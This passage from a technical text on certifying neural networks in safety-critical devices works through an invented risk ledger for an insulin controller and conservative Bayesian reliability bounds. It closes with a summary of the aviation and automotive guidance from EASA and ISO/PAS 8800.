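### A ledger for one device

Each kind of evidence leaves some risk uncovered, so developers need a way to add up the remaining risks. The union bound, used earlier to correct for testing several candidates, does this provided that the list of possible causes of harm is complete.

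An insulin device might have two protections. A verifier has proved that the network's dose is suitable for every combination of readings in a set X, and an output layer caps total insulin over several hours. If no dose satisfies all the rules, a simple backup program takes over. The figures below are invented.

| Cause of harm | Evidence | Bound per use |
|---|---|---|
| The input lies outside X | 300,000 recorded inputs, all inside X | 10⁻⁵ |
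| No dose is allowed, and the backup fails | Analysis of the rules, tests of the backup | 10⁻⁷ |
| The specification omits a hazard that then occurs | Hazard analysis, expert judgement | 10⁻⁴ |
| A hardware fault corrupts the dose | Failure data for the components | 10⁻⁸ |
| **Total** | | **1.1 × 10⁻⁴** |

Ordinary errors inside X have no separate line because the proof rules them out. A cautious engineer would add a line for a possible bug in the verifier.

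The total depends mostly on the largest entry, missing hazards, which also has the weakest evidence. Making the hardware a thousand times more reliable would leave the total at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A check that detects inputs outside X and hands them to a fallback that fails at most once in a hundred uses would reduce the first line to 10⁻⁷, but the total would still be 10⁻⁴. At 105,000 recommendations a year, even that bound allows about ten harmful doses per device each year. To lower it substantially, developers have to look for missing hazards.

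The check helps more when the inputs shift. If sales to children raise the share of inputs outside X to one in a thousand, the total failure rate without the check is 1.1 × 10⁻³. With the check and a fallback that works equally well for children, it stays at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

Each line has its own confidence level, and the chances that the bounds are wrong also add up. Four bounds at 95% give only 80% confidence that all four are true. For 95% confidence overall, each bound needs 98.75%, which raises the first line to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The third line isn't based on a sample, so its confidence level is a matter of judgement.

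### How confidence in the design shortens testing

While the ledger adds separate causes of failure, conservative Bayesian inference combines two kinds of evidence about the same failure probability, p, namely reasons to trust the design and a record of use without failure. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of p, and no engineer can justify one in detail. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the conservative version requires only a few beliefs about p. It updates every prior that fits those beliefs on the evidence and reports the worst result.

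Suppose the design and its proofs make an assessor confident, with probability c, that the device never fails, so that p = 0. The assessor wants to know whether p ≤ b after n uses without a failure. The worst prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − c, just above b, because among the unacceptable values this is the one most likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr[p ≤ b] ≥ c/(c + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ).

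The table shows how many clean uses this requires for b = 10⁻⁶.

| Initial confidence that p = 0 | Uses for 95% confidence | Uses for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million | 6.8 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 2.4 million |
| 95% | None | 1.7 million |

Held-out testing alone needs 3.0 million failure-free tests for 95% confidence that the failure probability p is at most 10⁻⁶, and 4.6 million for 99% confidence. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the network never fails, the first figure falls by three quarters. If the assessor is 90% sure only that p ≤ 10⁻⁷, 0.83 million failure-free uses are enough for 95% confidence.

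The same reasoning improves predictions. With 90% initial confidence that p = 0, the chance that a system runs without failure for as long again as it already has is at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for an observer who begins in ignorance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a scheme for self-driving vehicles based on such predictions. The operator starts with a small deployment to limit the early risk and expands it in stages as the record of safe operation grows.

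The result depends heavily on c. In the row for 95%, the assessor needs no testing to reach 95% confidence, because that confidence was assumed at the start. The value of c has to come from evidence independent of the operating record, such as a proof, a hard constraint or a backup simple enough to be possibly perfect. A good average score alone gives little reason to believe that p is zero for a large network.

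The formula also assumes that uses fail independently. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to badly misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor allows for correlation, a longer record without failures can eventually lower their confidence.

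Suppose, for example, that the assessor is 90% sure that a device fails independently with probability 10⁻⁷ on each use. The only alternative the assessor considers is that the device has a 10⁻⁶ chance of being one that fails on every use, and otherwise never fails. A device of the second kind is almost certain to complete 30 million uses without a failure, while one of the first kind has only a 5% chance of doing so. After 30 million clean uses, the assessor's confidence in the 10⁻⁷ failure rate therefore falls from 90% to 31%. Confidence that the failure probability p is exactly zero would not fall in this way, because a perfect device always has a clean record.

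*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites methods that use a system's operating record from before a software change to support claims about the new version. These methods assume that the change was an improvement. For a retrained network, that assumption needs its own evidence, because the network can perform better on average but fail in new ways.

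### What aviation and automotive guidance asks for

Regulators and standards bodies also ask for both kinds of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside human crews. On the design side, applicants have to define the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system may operate) and show that their data represent it. They also have to manage the training process and provide bounds on how well the network generalises to new inputs.

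EASA asks applicants to test the trained model on independent data, and then to verify it again in the form that runs on the aircraft, because compression and new hardware can introduce changes.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, supplements the existing standards on hardware and software faults and on hazards that arise without any fault. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle, then choose an architecture, data and training measures to meet them. Verification and validation provide evidence for a structured argument that the component is safe enough. The specification also covers monitoring after release, when developers can check whether the inputs still match those assumed in the argument.
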